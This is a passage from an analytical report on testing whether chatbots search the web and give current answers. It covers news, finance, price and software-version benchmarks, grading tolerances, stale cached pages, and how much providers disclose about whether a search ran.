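In the first pair, Claude leads by eight points with the shared tool and trails by fifty with the makers' services. Chance could just about explain the eight-point lead, but not the fifty-point gap. Claude is the same model in both columns, so its 40% must be mostly due to the setup around the model. Zhang and colleagues list differences in instructions, search limits, search engines and each model's familiarity with the tool as possible causes. They did not control how many searches the services ran.

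Other evidence suggests that the 40% is not typical of Anthropic's search service. Suzgun and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Anthropic's own search tool, and it got about three quarters of their free-response news questions right. In Braintrust's test, the newer Claude did equally well with either tool. A setting or fault specific to the first experiment would explain the difference, but only that experiment's logs could confirm it.

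A model test gives every model the same search engine, instructions and limits, so differences in the scores come from the models and from how well each one fits the setup. It is the right test for a developer choosing which model to build on. A product test takes each company's service as it is sold. This is closer to what customers get, although the services tested are still not the consumer apps, and a low score could be due to the model, the search engine or hidden instructions. The logs also contain less detail than those from a model test. According to Braintrust, OpenAI's and Anthropic's services return the queries and the cited pages, but not the passages the model read.

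The search tool can also affect whether a model searches. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 3.6% of the questions without searching when it had the You.com tool, but 0.9% when it had Anthropic's. Testers should therefore name both the model and the tool when they report an invocation rate.

### The same questions eight months later

When Braintrust ran its questions, the newest event in them was almost eight months old, although LiveNewsBench was scheduled to have newer questions by then. The test is therefore a good measure of how quickly a live benchmark goes out of date.

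Without searching, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly answered 64% of the questions about events in May 2025 and 34% of those about December. Its scores did not decline in this way when it used the You.com tool. Searching added 18 percentage points for the oldest events and 53 for the most recent. A tester who used only the old questions might conclude that search hardly helps the model.

The model probably learned these facts from ordinary news reports rather than from the published benchmark. Zhang and colleagues released all the questions together, so leaked answers should have helped the model equally with every month. If it had trained only on the benchmark's training set, which ends in September, its score should have dropped suddenly in October, but it scored 53% in September and 52% in October.

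Braintrust apparently counted the 200 verified questions twice. It reports 1,329 questions but only 1,129 distinct ones, and the extra 200 are from November and December, the same months as the verified questions. This gives recent events extra weight in the averages but doesn't affect the comparison between months.

LiveNewsBench has a more basic limitation as a test of whether models search when they should. The models skipped searching in only 0.95% of all Braintrust's runs with search available. One question asks for the number of service games the tennis player Carlos Alcaraz lost on the way to the 2022 US Open title, plus the number of sets he played on the way to the 2025 title. A model is unlikely to try to answer that from memory. A test of the decision to search needs many questions that seem easy, such as who the mayor of New York is, because chatbots make mistakes on those.

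### Other sources of new questions

*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) consists of questions for which a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful pages. The work took six researchers eight months. The hardest set contains 111 questions that several models had failed in 10 to 15 attempts. GPT-5 later got 43% of these right with search and 15% without. On a larger set of 254 questions, search results lowered the score of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from 22% to 11%. SealQA is therefore a useful test of how models handle bad search results. But like FreshQA, it updates only the answers, not the questions, and Gemini 3 Pro got 46.5% of the larger set right without search.

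*LiveSearchBench* (2025) finds new facts by comparing two copies of Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain, from different dates. It turns statements added or changed between those dates into questions and uses a database query to confirm that each has exactly one answer. The same method produced an old set, covering changes from late 2021, and a new set, covering changes from mid-2025. Without search, Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model in the experiment, scored 21% on the old set and 7% on the new one. When given search results, it scored 53% and 27%.

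The paper's conclusion that search helps much more with new facts is true of proportional gains, but this model gained more points on the old set (32) than on the new one (20). New facts seem harder to find as well as harder to remember, though the new questions may simply be more difficult. A recent Wikidata entry can also record an old fact. All the models were small (3 to 14 billion parameters), so the results may not apply to current chatbots.

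Wang and colleagues plan to update EvoBrowseComp every year, each time removing the questions that most leading models can answer without tools. This is a sensible rule for any live benchmark because it depends on what models can answer from their training, not just on how old a question is. People checked a sample of 400 questions and found problems with the evidence or wording in about 12% of them.

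Updating a test yearly or even quarterly is too slow for breaking news. *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) generates about 2,000 multiple-choice questions from the previous day's articles for roughly $4. Some of the questions don't require the news, such as when the boxer George Foreman was born, but a closed-book run, in which the model answers without looking anything up, can identify many of these.

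### A test that separates the causes of failure

A tester can learn why a chatbot fails on news by asking it the same questions with no search tool, with optional search and with compulsory search. In the optional condition, the model can choose whether to search, and ideally the prompt doesn't mention searching. In the compulsory condition, the software requires at least one search before the answer. The tester keeps the model version, the date in the prompt, the search engine and the limit on searches the same throughout.

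The table gives invented results for four chatbots on 200 questions:

| | No search | Optional search | Compulsory search | Questions searched when optional | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 10% | 60% | 90% | 125 | It searches too rarely |
| Chatbot B | 10% | 60% | 62% | 192 | It searches badly or misreads the results |
| Chatbot C | 55% | 60% | 62% | 143 | It already knows many of the answers |
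| Chatbot D | 40% | 60% | 50% | 120 | Searching spoils some answers it knew |

All four chatbots score 60% when they can choose whether to search, so the usual test would rank them equal. Chatbot A gains 30 points when it has to search. The log is consistent with missed searches explaining this gain, because the accuracy formula gives 0.625 × 90% + 0.375 × 10% = 60%. If A had already searched on 190 questions, missed searches could not explain a 30-point gain, and the tester would have to look for another difference between the conditions.

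Chatbot B gains almost nothing from compulsory search, so instructing it to search more would waste money. To find out whether it has trouble finding the right page or reading it, the tester can add a run in which the model is given the correct article, as Li and colleagues did. If B then scores 95%, it reads well and the problem is its queries or the search engine. If it still scores near 62%, a better search engine won't help much.

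Chatbot C's results reflect the questions more than the chatbot, so the tester needs newer questions. Chatbot D chooses fairly well when to search. Its pattern of results should be rare with real news, because a model has few correct memories of recent events that a search could lead it to replace with wrong answers.

The three conditions have to run at about the same time, preferably within minutes of each other for each question and in random order. In the first weeks of RealTimeQA, Kasai and colleagues found that accuracy held up for about a day after the questions came out and then fell substantially. If the optional run took place on Monday and the compulsory run on Thursday, any difference could simply reflect changes in the search results.

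Each question also needs several runs. If a chatbot searches on a given question 80% of the time, one run has a 20% chance of showing it answer without searching, and five runs have a 67% chance of showing this at least once. The test still needs many different questions, since a score of 60% on 200 questions has a margin of error of about seven points.

Comparing results question by question makes better use of the data than comparing averages. In Braintrust's test, GPT-5.6 Terra got 117 questions right only with the You.com tool and 69 only with OpenAI's, so its 3.7-point lead with You.com is probably real. For Claude Sonnet 5, the counts were 102 and 96, so the two tools were about equally accurate on average but failed on different questions.

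The log should contain the model's raw output, every query, the text of the results and the time of each call. Without these records, a chatbot like Kimi, whose calls often don't run, would look like chatbot B. Saved results also help find errors in the answer key. In Braintrust's test, every setup found that the Dutch party Forum for Democracy had risen from three seats to seven, a gain of four, but the key listed a gain of three.

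Graders make mistakes too. Braintrust tried marking answers correct only if they contained the expected text, which rejected 6,548 answers that a language model grader had accepted. Text matching also accepted some wrong answers. One question asked how many days longer China's visa-free stay for South Koreans is than South Korea's for Chinese tour groups. The correct answer was 15 days. Claude answered that both stays were 15 days and the difference was zero, which passed because it contained "15 days".

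All of this works only if the right answer stays the same during the test. LiveNewsBench leaves out questions whose answers may change, while *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) uses a program to fetch the current answer from a website when the test runs.

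## Prices, product releases and other answers that keep changing

LiveNewsBench and LiveBrowseComp both leave out questions whose answers may change. Zhang and colleagues did this to make grading easier. A chatbot can therefore do well on both tests and still quote last week's price for a laptop, or name an old version of a program as the latest.

The answer to a question about a past event can keep changing. When Braintrust ran the LiveNewsBench questions with You.com search, the models answered 88% of the sports questions correctly but only 75% of those on disasters and accidents. Braintrust notes that disaster questions often concern death tolls and damage estimates, which change as a story develops. Allowing up to four times as many search results raised the disaster score to 80%. Across all topics, the larger searches returned text dated further from the event, which may have helped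 with disasters because later reports tend to contain the settled figures.

### What a correct answer contains

For a fact that never changes, an answer key only needs the value. For a changing fact, it also needs the time at which the value held, the source that decides it, and a tolerance, meaning how far an answer may differ and still count as right. With invented values, a key might look like this:

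| Question | Value | Time | Source | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest closing price of a share | $113.82 | last completed trading day | stock exchange | rounding only |
| Price of a pair of headphones | €179 with tax | 5 December 2026, 14:00 | the shop's German website | none |
| Latest version of a program | 4.2.1 | 5 December 2026, 14:00 | the developer's release page | none; test versions don't count |
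| Death toll of a flood | 41 | 5 December 2026, 18:00 | the interior ministry | any official figure from that afternoon |

The correct answer to a question can date from well before the question is asked. *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial questions, separates the date of the test from the date of the value. On Monday 14 September 2026, the latest closing price of a US share was from Friday 11 September. A Chinese deposit rate of 1.30% dated from 15 January and was still the latest figure in mid-September. So an old date on a page doesn't prove that the answer is outdated.

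Another option is to put the date in the question, as Li and colleagues often do by starting with a phrase such as "As of February 26, 2025". This keeps the answer key valid, but a chatbot tested later has to find a past value, which can be harder than finding the current one. Dated questions can still be ambiguous. Reviewers rejected one that asked how many strains of HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, the updated vaccine protects against.

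### How a search returns an old answer

A search tool should stop a model from inventing a share price, as Qwen3 did with Apple's, but the price it finds can still be out of date. Search engines store a page's text when their software visits it, so a chatbot that answers from the search snippet without opening the page gets the price as of that visit. Opening the page doesn't help if the provider supplies a stored copy.

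As the tests of date filters showed, a page's date doesn't reliably indicate how old its information is. A shop can update its opening hours today and leave last year's price list on the same page.

A current price can also be wrong for the user, since shops charge different prices in different countries. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, ran into this problem when they tested shopping advice from the Netherlands. OpenAI's API let them set the user's location to Amsterdam. Google's API for Gemini had no such setting and could infer the location only from the request's IP address. An app whose server is in Virginia may therefore give a user in Amsterdam a price in dollars without Dutch tax.

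How much the age of a copy matters depends on how often the price changes. Suppose the price of the headphones has a 5% chance of changing in any given hour. It then has a 95% chance of lasting one hour, and a copy from 12 hours ago is still right with a chance of 0.95¹², or about 54%. In general, if the hourly chance of a change is *q*, a copy that is *h* hours old is still right with a chance of (1 − *q*)^*h*. (This ignores prices that change and then change back.)

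| Chance of a change per hour | Copy 1 hour old | Copy 12 hours old | Copy 3 days old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 93% |
| 1% | 99% | 89% | 48% |
| 5% | 95% | 54% | 2% |
| 20% | 80% | 7% | practically 0% |

A three-day-old copy is usually fine if the price rarely changes, but almost useless if the price has a 5% chance of changing each hour. The tool log will contain a successful search in both cases.

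### Grading against the wrong time

The same arithmetic applies to the answer key. Suppose a tester writes down 200 prices at 22:00 and puts the questions to two chatbots at 10:00 the next morning. One chatbot reads live pages. The other reads copies that its provider happened to store at 22:00. With a 5% chance of a change per hour, the expected scores are:

| | Graded with prices from 22:00 | Graded with prices from 10:00 |
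|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that reads live pages | 54% | 100% |
| Chatbot that reads 12-hour-old copies | 100% | 54% |

With the old key, the tester would mark 46% of the first chatbot's correct answers wrong and conclude that the second was better. Even with a key only six hours off, the tester would mark about 26% of the correct answers wrong. Vu and colleagues therefore ask developers to run FreshQA as soon as possible after each update.

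Wang and colleagues measured how quickly the answers to a set of financial questions go out of date. They keep the wording of each question fixed and store a program that gets the current answer from a financial database every day. Between 14 and 16 September 2026, the answers to 76 of 109 questions changed at least once, mostly for questions about share prices and trading volumes. Even with the permitted tolerances, the previous day's answers would have been wrong for 61% of the questions on one day and 62% on the next.

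Some outdated answers became correct again. The daily price change of one Hong Kong share, rounded to the cent, was −0.01 Hong Kong dollars on Monday, 0.01 on Tuesday and −0.01 on Wednesday. A chatbot that repeated Monday's answer on Wednesday would have been marked correct without finding anything new. One matching value is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot has current information, and testers should repeat the question on several days.

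### Financial data

Finance has the most detailed tests of changing answers, probably because the correct values are easy to get from databases. In *FINSEARCHCOMP*, Hu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested 21 chatbots and models in August 2025. Of their 635 questions, 244 were about current data, such as IBM's latest closing price or the day's dollar–baht exchange rate. They graded the answers to these after the markets had closed, so that the reference values were no longer changing.

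The tolerance depended on the type of question. For major shares and indices, Hu and colleagues allowed only rounding differences. For smaller regional indices, they accepted any value between the day's low and high, and for exchange rates they extended that range slightly. In an example from their grading instructions, the latest rate was 7.1871 yuan to the dollar, but 7.1905 also counted because the rate had been between 7.1855 and 7.1934 that day. This is fair to a chatbot that answered earlier in the day, but it also means the test can't distinguish a live rate from one several hours old.

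| Questions about current data | Global markets | Greater China |
|---|---|---|
| Financial experts with search tools | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4, website | 87.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, website | 76.9% | 60.4% |
| DouBao, website | 61.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, website | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, API with Google Search | 42.5% | 28.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, YuanBao website with a financial data tool | 53.7% | 84.7% |
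| DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's own website | 17.9% | 56.8% |

Models without search scored almost zero, so memory and lucky guesses explain almost none of these results. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 30 points higher on both sets of questions on YuanBao, a chatbot from the Chinese company Tencent, where it had direct access to financial data. The two websites may differ in other ways, but the size of the gain suggests that ordinary web search was a large part of the problem. Hu and colleagues trace the failures to searches that never ran, outdated pages, and wrong choices between conflicting sources.

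The scores are less precise than they look. A language model graded the answers, and it agreed with people on about 92% of those about current data, compared with at least 95% for historical questions. Its instructions also include an incorrectly graded example, in which a chatbot correctly reports that Nvidia's share price fell 0.59% by the close, then adds that it lost another 0.47% in after-hours trading. The sample verdict gives the answer no credit because it compares the after-hours figure with the reference value for the close. A grader that followed this example could penalise chatbots for adding a correct price from a different time.

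Newer models still make many mistakes on such questions. The six that Wang and colleagues tested in 2026 got between 71% and 77% right with ordinary web search. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 76.7%, Claude Opus 5 76.2% and GPT-6 Astra 74.5%. If the ranking used about 110 questions, like the daily sets, the margin of error is about eight points, so the order of the models means little. These scores can't be compared with those from August 2025, because Wang and colleagues had dropped types of question that every model got right in an earlier run.

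The prompt gave the date and told the models to rely on search results, not memory. The models usually searched several times, so few of the errors came from failing to search. More often, the models found a number that didn't quite match the question. For the yield on two-year Chinese government bonds, some reported 1.247% from a site that collects data from elsewhere, while the official figure was 1.2439%. For a rarely traded Hong Kong share, models gave figures for a day with no trades instead of the last day it was traded.

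A model's overall score can stay the same while its results on many individual questions change. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 57 of 85 questions right on both 14 and 16 September, but 11 right answers had become wrong and 11 wrong ones right. Changing prices don't explain the losses well. The model had a net gain of six on the 56 questions whose correct answers changed between the two dates, and a net loss of six on the 29 whose correct answers stayed the same. These were single runs, so chance may have played a large part.

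Accepting approximate answers can raise a chatbot's score considerably. Daloopa's *An Open Source Benchmark to Measure LLM Accuracy in Financial Retrieval* reports that ChatGPT gave the exact figure for 64.2% of single-number questions about companies. The score rises to 76.0% if answers within 1% count as correct, and to 81.8% with a tolerance of 5%. A 5% tolerance may be reasonable for a company's annual revenue, which sources round differently, but it would be far too generous for a share price. Most shares move by less than 5% in a day, so yesterday's price would usually be marked correct.

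Daloopa also reports that Claude reached 91.6% when connected to Daloopa's data. The company sells that data, so this figure needs an independent check. The other financial scores aren't fully independent either. Most of the FinSearchComp team works at ByteDance, which makes DouBao. StepFun, the company behind *LiveSearch*, included its own model in the ranking.

Most of these tests grade only the number. FinSearchComp's graders had instructions to ignore dates, so a chatbot could give the wrong date for a correct price and still get full marks. *FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) grades the evidence together with the answer, including whether the information was valid for the period in question. This is closer to what a user needs, because a price without a date is hard to check or act on.

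### DailyQA and other changing facts

*DailyQA* (Cheng and Dou, 2025) covers a much wider range of facts. Each week, its software looks for changes in Wikipedia's infoboxes, the summary tables beside many articles, and turns them into about 3,000 questions, such as how many career points the basketball player LeBron James has scored. The software can then use the page's edit history to find the answer for any date. The edit history records when someone updated Wikipedia, which can be later than the change itself.

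Cheng and Dou tested several models on questions from the week of 12 January 2025, asking for the answers as of 19 January. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, got 12% right without search, 26% with snippets from a search engine, 48% with the full pages, and 50% when software picked out the most relevant passages. So a chatbot that reads only snippets can miss a lot, even when the right pages are in its results.

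The models did much worse on facts that kept changing. Qwen2.5-72B got 30% of these right, compared with 69% of the facts that stayed the same after the first week. The other three models had similar gaps. But one of those models came out on 20 January, so at least some of the searches took place after the date in the questions. By then, a live page might contain a newer value, which the answer key would count as wrong. This may explain part of the gap.

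Two obvious remedies made Qwen's results worse. Adding the date to the search query lowered its score from 50% to 39%, and favouring passages from pages modified shortly before that date lowered it to 31%. Cheng and Dou suspect that the search engine handled the dated queries badly and that modification dates were misleading or missing. The results show that sorting pages by date is not a reliable way to find current information, but dates may still help newer models, which write their own queries. *HoH* (2025), another benchmark built from changes in Wikipedia, uses a mock search engine, which should let researchers study the effect of outdated pages without the web changing during the test.

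RT-QA, the benchmark in *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows*, avoids the mismatch by computing each correct answer while the model works on the question. Its 320 questions, in Chinese, cover subjects such as weather, finance and museum exhibitions. In January 2026, the best of eight models got 46.5% right, Claude 4.5 got 43.0% and GPT-5.2 got 41.0%. About 20% of the failures came from relying on search snippets without opening the official site.

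Another 20% involved dates, although the prompt included the exact time. In one case, a model had to identify a city from an event in October 2025 and then find the exhibitions opening at its museum "this month". It correctly identified Shenzhen but searched for exhibitions in October 2025 instead of January 2026. Adding instructions about dates and real-time information raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy in steps from 16% to 31%, so better prompts can help but don't fix most of the errors.

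The paper also credits a stricter warning about dates with fixing this confusion on questions with one intermediate step, because accuracy rose from 33.0% on the first day of testing to 40.4% with the warning. But accuracy had already reached 40.2% without the warning on 15 January, so this comparison provides hardly any evidence that the warning helped.

Programs that compute the answers can fail too. In the paper's example, a program that lists the next day's performances at a Beijing theatre ran on 31 October and again on 1 November. Both outputs give the next day as 1 November, but the first lists no performances and the second lists three. Either the second date is a misprint or one of the answers is wrong.

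### Shopping assistants

A shopping assistant has to find the right product before it can quote the correct price. In *ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5.2 scored 17.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 15.8% on product searches with many requirements. These scores measure whether the models found suitable products, not whether the prices were current. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls keeping new models, prices and availability up to date "a major engineering pain-point" for shopping assistants.

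*ComboShoppingBench* (2026) does check prices. The assistant buys a basket of goods with coupons, and a program recalculates the cost from the products and coupons the assistant chose. The answer must state the price of each item, the total before discounts, the delivery fee and the final payment. The check shows whether the assistant reports its own order correctly. An assistant could pass and still quote an outdated price for something it found on the open web, so that needs a separate test.

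Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show how difficult such a test would be. In September 2026, they sent 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini three times each, typically about two hours apart, through both the public websites and the APIs. The recommended products often changed between repetitions. A tester who asks what a good pair of headphones costs could therefore get two different prices that are both correct. A test of price accuracy has to specify the exact product, shop and country in each question.

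ChatGPT and Gemini also display mostly different sites on their websites than through their APIs. Of all the sites ChatGPT displayed for a question through either route, only 12% on average appeared in both. For Gemini the figure was 15%. An API test may therefore use prices from different shops than a customer sees on the website, even when both requests are sent within a second of each other. The researchers didn't check prices, so their results don't show which route is more accurate.

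### Software versions and new products

The answer to "What is the latest version?" can depend on what counts as a release. A developer may publish a test version months before the finished one, or make an update available in one country first. Whoever writes the answer key has to decide in advance which of these count.

There is less direct evidence on such questions than on finance. *LiveSearchBench* mentions software versions as an example of changing knowledge. DailyQA's method should capture them, because Wikipedia's infoboxes for programs usually include the latest release. Cheng and Dou don't report a separate score for them, but on their science and technology questions as a whole, the four models they tested got 43% to 48% right, and Perplexity got 47%.

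A chatbot may also deny that a newly released product exists, probably for the same reason that some chatbots denied Maduro's capture. The mistake is easier to make when a product has a version number, because a name like "Fable 5.2" looks like a typo for the older "Fable 5.1".

To measure this, a tester could ask a chatbot about recent releases, pairing each with an invented product that has an equally plausible name. A chatbot that denied or accepted every unfamiliar name would not score well. The tester could check the tool log to see whether the chatbot searched before each denial. A good answer about an invented product would say that the chatbot searched and found no such release as of that day.

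Questions about invented products also need an expiry date, because a real product may later have the same name. If a tester had made up the name "Fable 5.2" as a trap in mid-October 2026, before Anthropic's prompt listed a real model of that name, the answer key would have been out of date by mid-November. A chatbot that searched then and correctly described the real model would have been marked wrong.

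## Telling users whether a search ran

A user who asks a chatbot for a price or a death toll usually can't judge the answer without looking it up, which is the work the chatbot was supposed to save. Knowing whether the chatbot searched the web would help. The provider's software has this information for every answer, but companies differ in how much of it they show users.

### Six levels of disclosure

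From least to most, a product can disclose:

| What the user gets | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | nothing | whether a search ran at all |
| A search indicator, such as "Searched the web" | a search ran | whether it found anything, and whether the answer used it |
| Source links | the answer points to these pages | whether the model read them, and whether they support the answer |
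| The queries | what the model looked for | what it found |
| The retrieval time | the answer can't reflect anything later | how old the pages already were |
| The full log | which calls ran and what they returned | why the model wrote what it did |

An indicator that a search ran is reliable only if the software generates it from the tool log. If the model itself writes "I searched the web," that may be false. Even a genuine indicator doesn't show whether the answer relied on the search results. One would have appeared above the answer in which ChatGPT found news of Maduro's capture but called it speculative.

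A link in an answer doesn't prove that the model ran a search or read the page. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that 7% of the links cited by OpenAI's GPT-4o models were missing from the models' own search logs. Either OpenAI had left those pages out of the logs, or the models had remembered the addresses from training. A model can also cite a link from its search results without opening the page. For its reasoning models, OpenAI records searching and opening a page as separate actions, so a log can show whether the model opened the page.

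The queries are probably the most underrated item on the list. They take up one line, and a user needs no technical knowledge to spot a wrong year or company in them. Someone who asked about company X in December 2026 and saw the query "company X CEO 2024" would know to ask again.

The time of a search only limits how current the answer can be. A product that displays "searched at 14:05" may still be relying on a copy of the page saved days earlier.

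A full log would let a user tell a skipped search from a failed one, but few people will read pages of search results to check one fact. The log is more useful to testers, if it is complete.

### Counting answers with no page fetched

Strauss and colleagues examined 13,929 answers collected in March and April 2025 by LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question. Although all eleven models had search available, the logs show no visit to any web page for 15.6% of the answers.

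| | GPT-4o models | Gemini models | Perplexity's Sonar models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| No page visit in the log | 1,242 (24%) | 817 (34%) | 120 (2%) |
| No citation | 1,309 (25%) | 2,198 (92%) | 663 (11%) |
| Share of uncited answers with no page visit in the log | 95% | 37% | 18% |

The last row follows from the counts, because Strauss and colleagues counted a citation only if the page was in the log. It shows that a missing link can be weak evidence that no search ran. With Sonar, more than four in five answers without a citation came after the model had visited at least one page.

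The 24% for GPT-4o probably reflects searches missing from the log rather than skipped searches. The tested models appear to be the search versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI offered through its Chat Completions interface. According to OpenAI's current documentation, search models on this interface always search before they respond. If that was already true in spring 2025, all 1,242 answers followed a search that the log didn't show.

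Strauss and colleagues suspected something similar. They noticed that the GPT-4o logs matched the citations almost perfectly, as if OpenAI had removed every page the answer didn't cite. If so, an answer with no citations would automatically have an empty log, which would explain the 95% in the table. In limited testing, they also saw far more page visits in ChatGPT itself than in the logs. Without the GPT-4o cases, 937 answers remain, or 6.7% of the total.

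Gemini's 34% is more credible as the share of answers given from memory, because Firebase (2025), Google's service for app developers, explained that a response contains a block of search data whenever the model decides to search. But even a correct count of unsearched answers is not an error rate, because people on LMArena also asked for help with code, games and creative writing, and Strauss and colleagues did not separate questions that needed a search from those that didn't.

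Their finding that Gemini gave no citation in 92% of answers also calls for caution, because they counted links and numbered references in the text. In the older response format that Google documented, the sources came in a separate data structure that matched passages to pages, and the developer had to insert the links. Some of the answers counted as having no citation may therefore have come with sources outside the text.

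To make such audits reliable, Strauss and colleagues propose a standard record of every search. Each retrieved page would carry an identifier and a relevance score, and both would stay attached until the final answer. Anyone with the record could then list the pages the model had seen and check which ones it cited. The researchers point out that software for recording this already exists.

The proposal mainly serves publishers, who want payment when a chatbot uses their pages. It would help less with skipped searches, because both fields belong to a retrieved page, and a skipped search retrieves none. A reader of the record couldn't tell whether the model had answered from memory or the search data was missing. The standard would also need a required field for the number of searches, with zero recorded explicitly.

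### What users and developers receive

OpenAI does not promise ChatGPT users that a search will run or that they will see the sources. It says ChatGPT "may automatically search" when a question could benefit from recent information, and its help page adds that a Sources button opens a list of cited and related pages "when available".

That button has become less visible. In its launch announcement, OpenAI placed it below the answer. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* (2026) reported in August that it sometimes appeared only in a three-dot menu. This may have been a test, but a user who sees no button can't conclude that there are no sources.

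Users can also have ChatGPT redo an answer with search, where that option is available. Like selecting search before asking, this helps only people who already suspect that the first answer came from memory.

Developers who use the companies' APIs get much more:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a search | a search record with a status | query, results and a count of searches | a search record | search results |
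| Queries | usually | yes | yes | not among the listed fields |
| Pages found but not cited | on request | yes | not among the listed fields | yes |
| Date of the page | not in the example record | when the site was last updated | not in the example record | date and last update, in a separate search service |

OpenAI offers the complete list of consulted pages only through its newer interface. According to the documentation, a search record will "usually (but not always)" include the queries, so a missing query doesn't mean the search failed.

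Anthropic encrypts the page content it returns, so a developer can't read everything the model read. The developer does see each page's address and title, plus up to 150 characters of any passage the answer cites. When a search fails, for example because the developer sent too many requests, the response still has the overall status "success", with the error recorded inside it. A search that matches nothing returns an empty list and no error. An app that checks only the overall status would miss both problems, and its user would see an ordinary answer.

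Anthropic also lets developers leave out of the response the records of searches whose results a program has already filtered. This makes responses shorter, but the app then has less to show a user who asks where an answer came from.

Google returns the model's search queries and links each cited passage to its source. It charges $14 per 1,000 queries after a free monthly allowance, so the bill is a second, rough record of how often the model searched.

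The available descriptions of Perplexity come from other companies' software that connects to its models. KosmoKrator lists citations and search results as part of a response. According to TanStack's *Perplexity Search*, results from Perplexity's separate search service can include a date and the time of the last update. The service apparently also sends its own clock time, which could serve as a retrieval time, but TanStack's software drops it.

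LangChain's *PerplexityChatInput* has one option that turns search off and another that turns on a "search classifier", a program that decides whether a question needs a search. LlamaIndex's example turns the classifier on. Perplexity's models can evidently answer without searching, although the company tells the public that it searches the web for any question. The settings are for developers, so they don't show how often Perplexity's own website answers without searching.

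### Display duties

In an app built on one of these services, the developer decides what the user sees, within the provider's limits. OpenAI requires developers who display information from the web to include citations as "prominent, clickable links".

Anthropic used to have nearly the same rule. In July 2025, its documentation required citations to be "clearly visible and clickable". The November 2026 version still requires citations when an app displays the model's output directly, but developers who rework the output first need only show citations "as appropriate", after consulting their lawyers. Many apps rework the output, so the requirement is now considerably looser.

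Google's main requirement concerns "search suggestions," which Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Search* makes a condition of using the service. *Use Google Search suggestions*, an unofficial copy of Google's documentation, explains that developers must display the queries that come with the answer. The rule goes back to at least 2024, when Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* allowed developers to show results only with these suggestions. Google has a commercial reason for the rule, since clicking a suggestion takes the user to Google, but it is still the best of these duties for users because it shows them the queries.

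All of these duties apply only to answers that use search results, so a developer can display an answer from the model's memory without any notice and still comply. The rules protect the owners of the pages and, in Google's case, its own search traffic, but they do nothing for a user who gets an outdated answer.

### Is a missed search a product defect?

The Tow Center's article in CJR argues that when a company advertises live search as keeping answers current, failing to search on a plain question about current events is "a product defect". It was replying to *Wired*, which had called the denials of Maduro's capture "expected behavior". The argument has three stated premises, and they hold to different degrees for the two chatbots that got the event wrong:

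| Premise | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| The company advertises live search as keeping answers current | yes, though it adds that ChatGPT will choose when to search | yes, for "any question" |
| The question plainly needed a search | yes | yes |
| The search did not run | probably | unclear; the company blamed a fraud flag |

Another unstated premise is that a product is defective if it fails in a straightforward case to do what its advertising leads people to expect. Much of the disagreement with *Wired* comes from two meanings of "expected". Engineers who know how language models work can predict such failures, but customers who have read the advertising are entitled to an up-to-date answer. A car that reliably stalls in cold weather disappoints its owner even if no mechanic is surprised. So the behaviour can be predictable, as *Wired* says, and still be a defect, as the Tow Center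 says.

CJR also complains that *Wired*'s view shifts responsibility to users, who would have to guess when a hidden system has decided not to search.

Companies could reply that searching adds cost and delay, which CJR also mentions. These are good reasons not to search when a user asks for a poem or says hello, but weak ones when the question is about news. Google's list price is 1.4 cents per query, and in 2024 Perplexity put current events at less than 3% of its searches. At that share, requiring one search for each current-events question would add about 0.04 cents per question, averaged over all questions, plus the cost of reading the results. Most people would also wait a few seconds to learn whether a president had been captured.

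The companies' general warnings about mistakes are no substitute for telling users whether a search ran. The warnings accompany every answer, so they can't help users decide which answers to check. If one news answer in twenty comes from memory, a user who has read the warning still can't tell which one.

OpenAI never promised that ChatGPT would search every time, and that would be a fair defence if ChatGPT had missed an obscure change in a company's management. It is less convincing for the biggest news story of the day, because a promise to choose when to search means little if it doesn't cover the obvious cases.

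A better reply is that any product fails sometimes, and nobody outside the companies knows how often this one does. The published tests of the Maduro question can't show whether it fails on one news question in 100,000, which would be an accident, or one in five, which would be a serious design fault. The Tow Center has made a good case that such a failure counts as a defect, but it hasn't shown how common it is.

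The missing notice is a stronger basis for criticism than the missing search. A notice costs almost nothing and causes no delay. Users should have received one whatever the reason for not searching, and providing it wouldn't require the company to promise that the model always searches when it should. "I haven't searched, and my information ends in September 2024" would have been an acceptable answer about Maduro, unlike the actual answer, "That didn't happen."

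### What laws and published rules require

Consumer law comes closest to covering a search that did not run. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices. Under the Commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also covers misleading claims and omissions.

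Perplexity's statement that it searches for any question would be easier to challenge under such rules than OpenAI's more careful wording. A regulator could also argue that companies omit something users need to know when they make remembered and searched answers look the same. Either case would require evidence of how often the failure occurs, and the companies hold the logs. Strauss and colleagues similarly think regulators can't enforce forthcoming disclosure rules in the EU and California without auditable records.

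The transparency rules in the EU's AI Act require chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, and to mark generated content so that software can detect it. Neither rule requires a chatbot to disclose whether it searched. The Act also requires automatic logs for "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring and law enforcement, but that category doesn't normally include a general chatbot that answers questions about the news.

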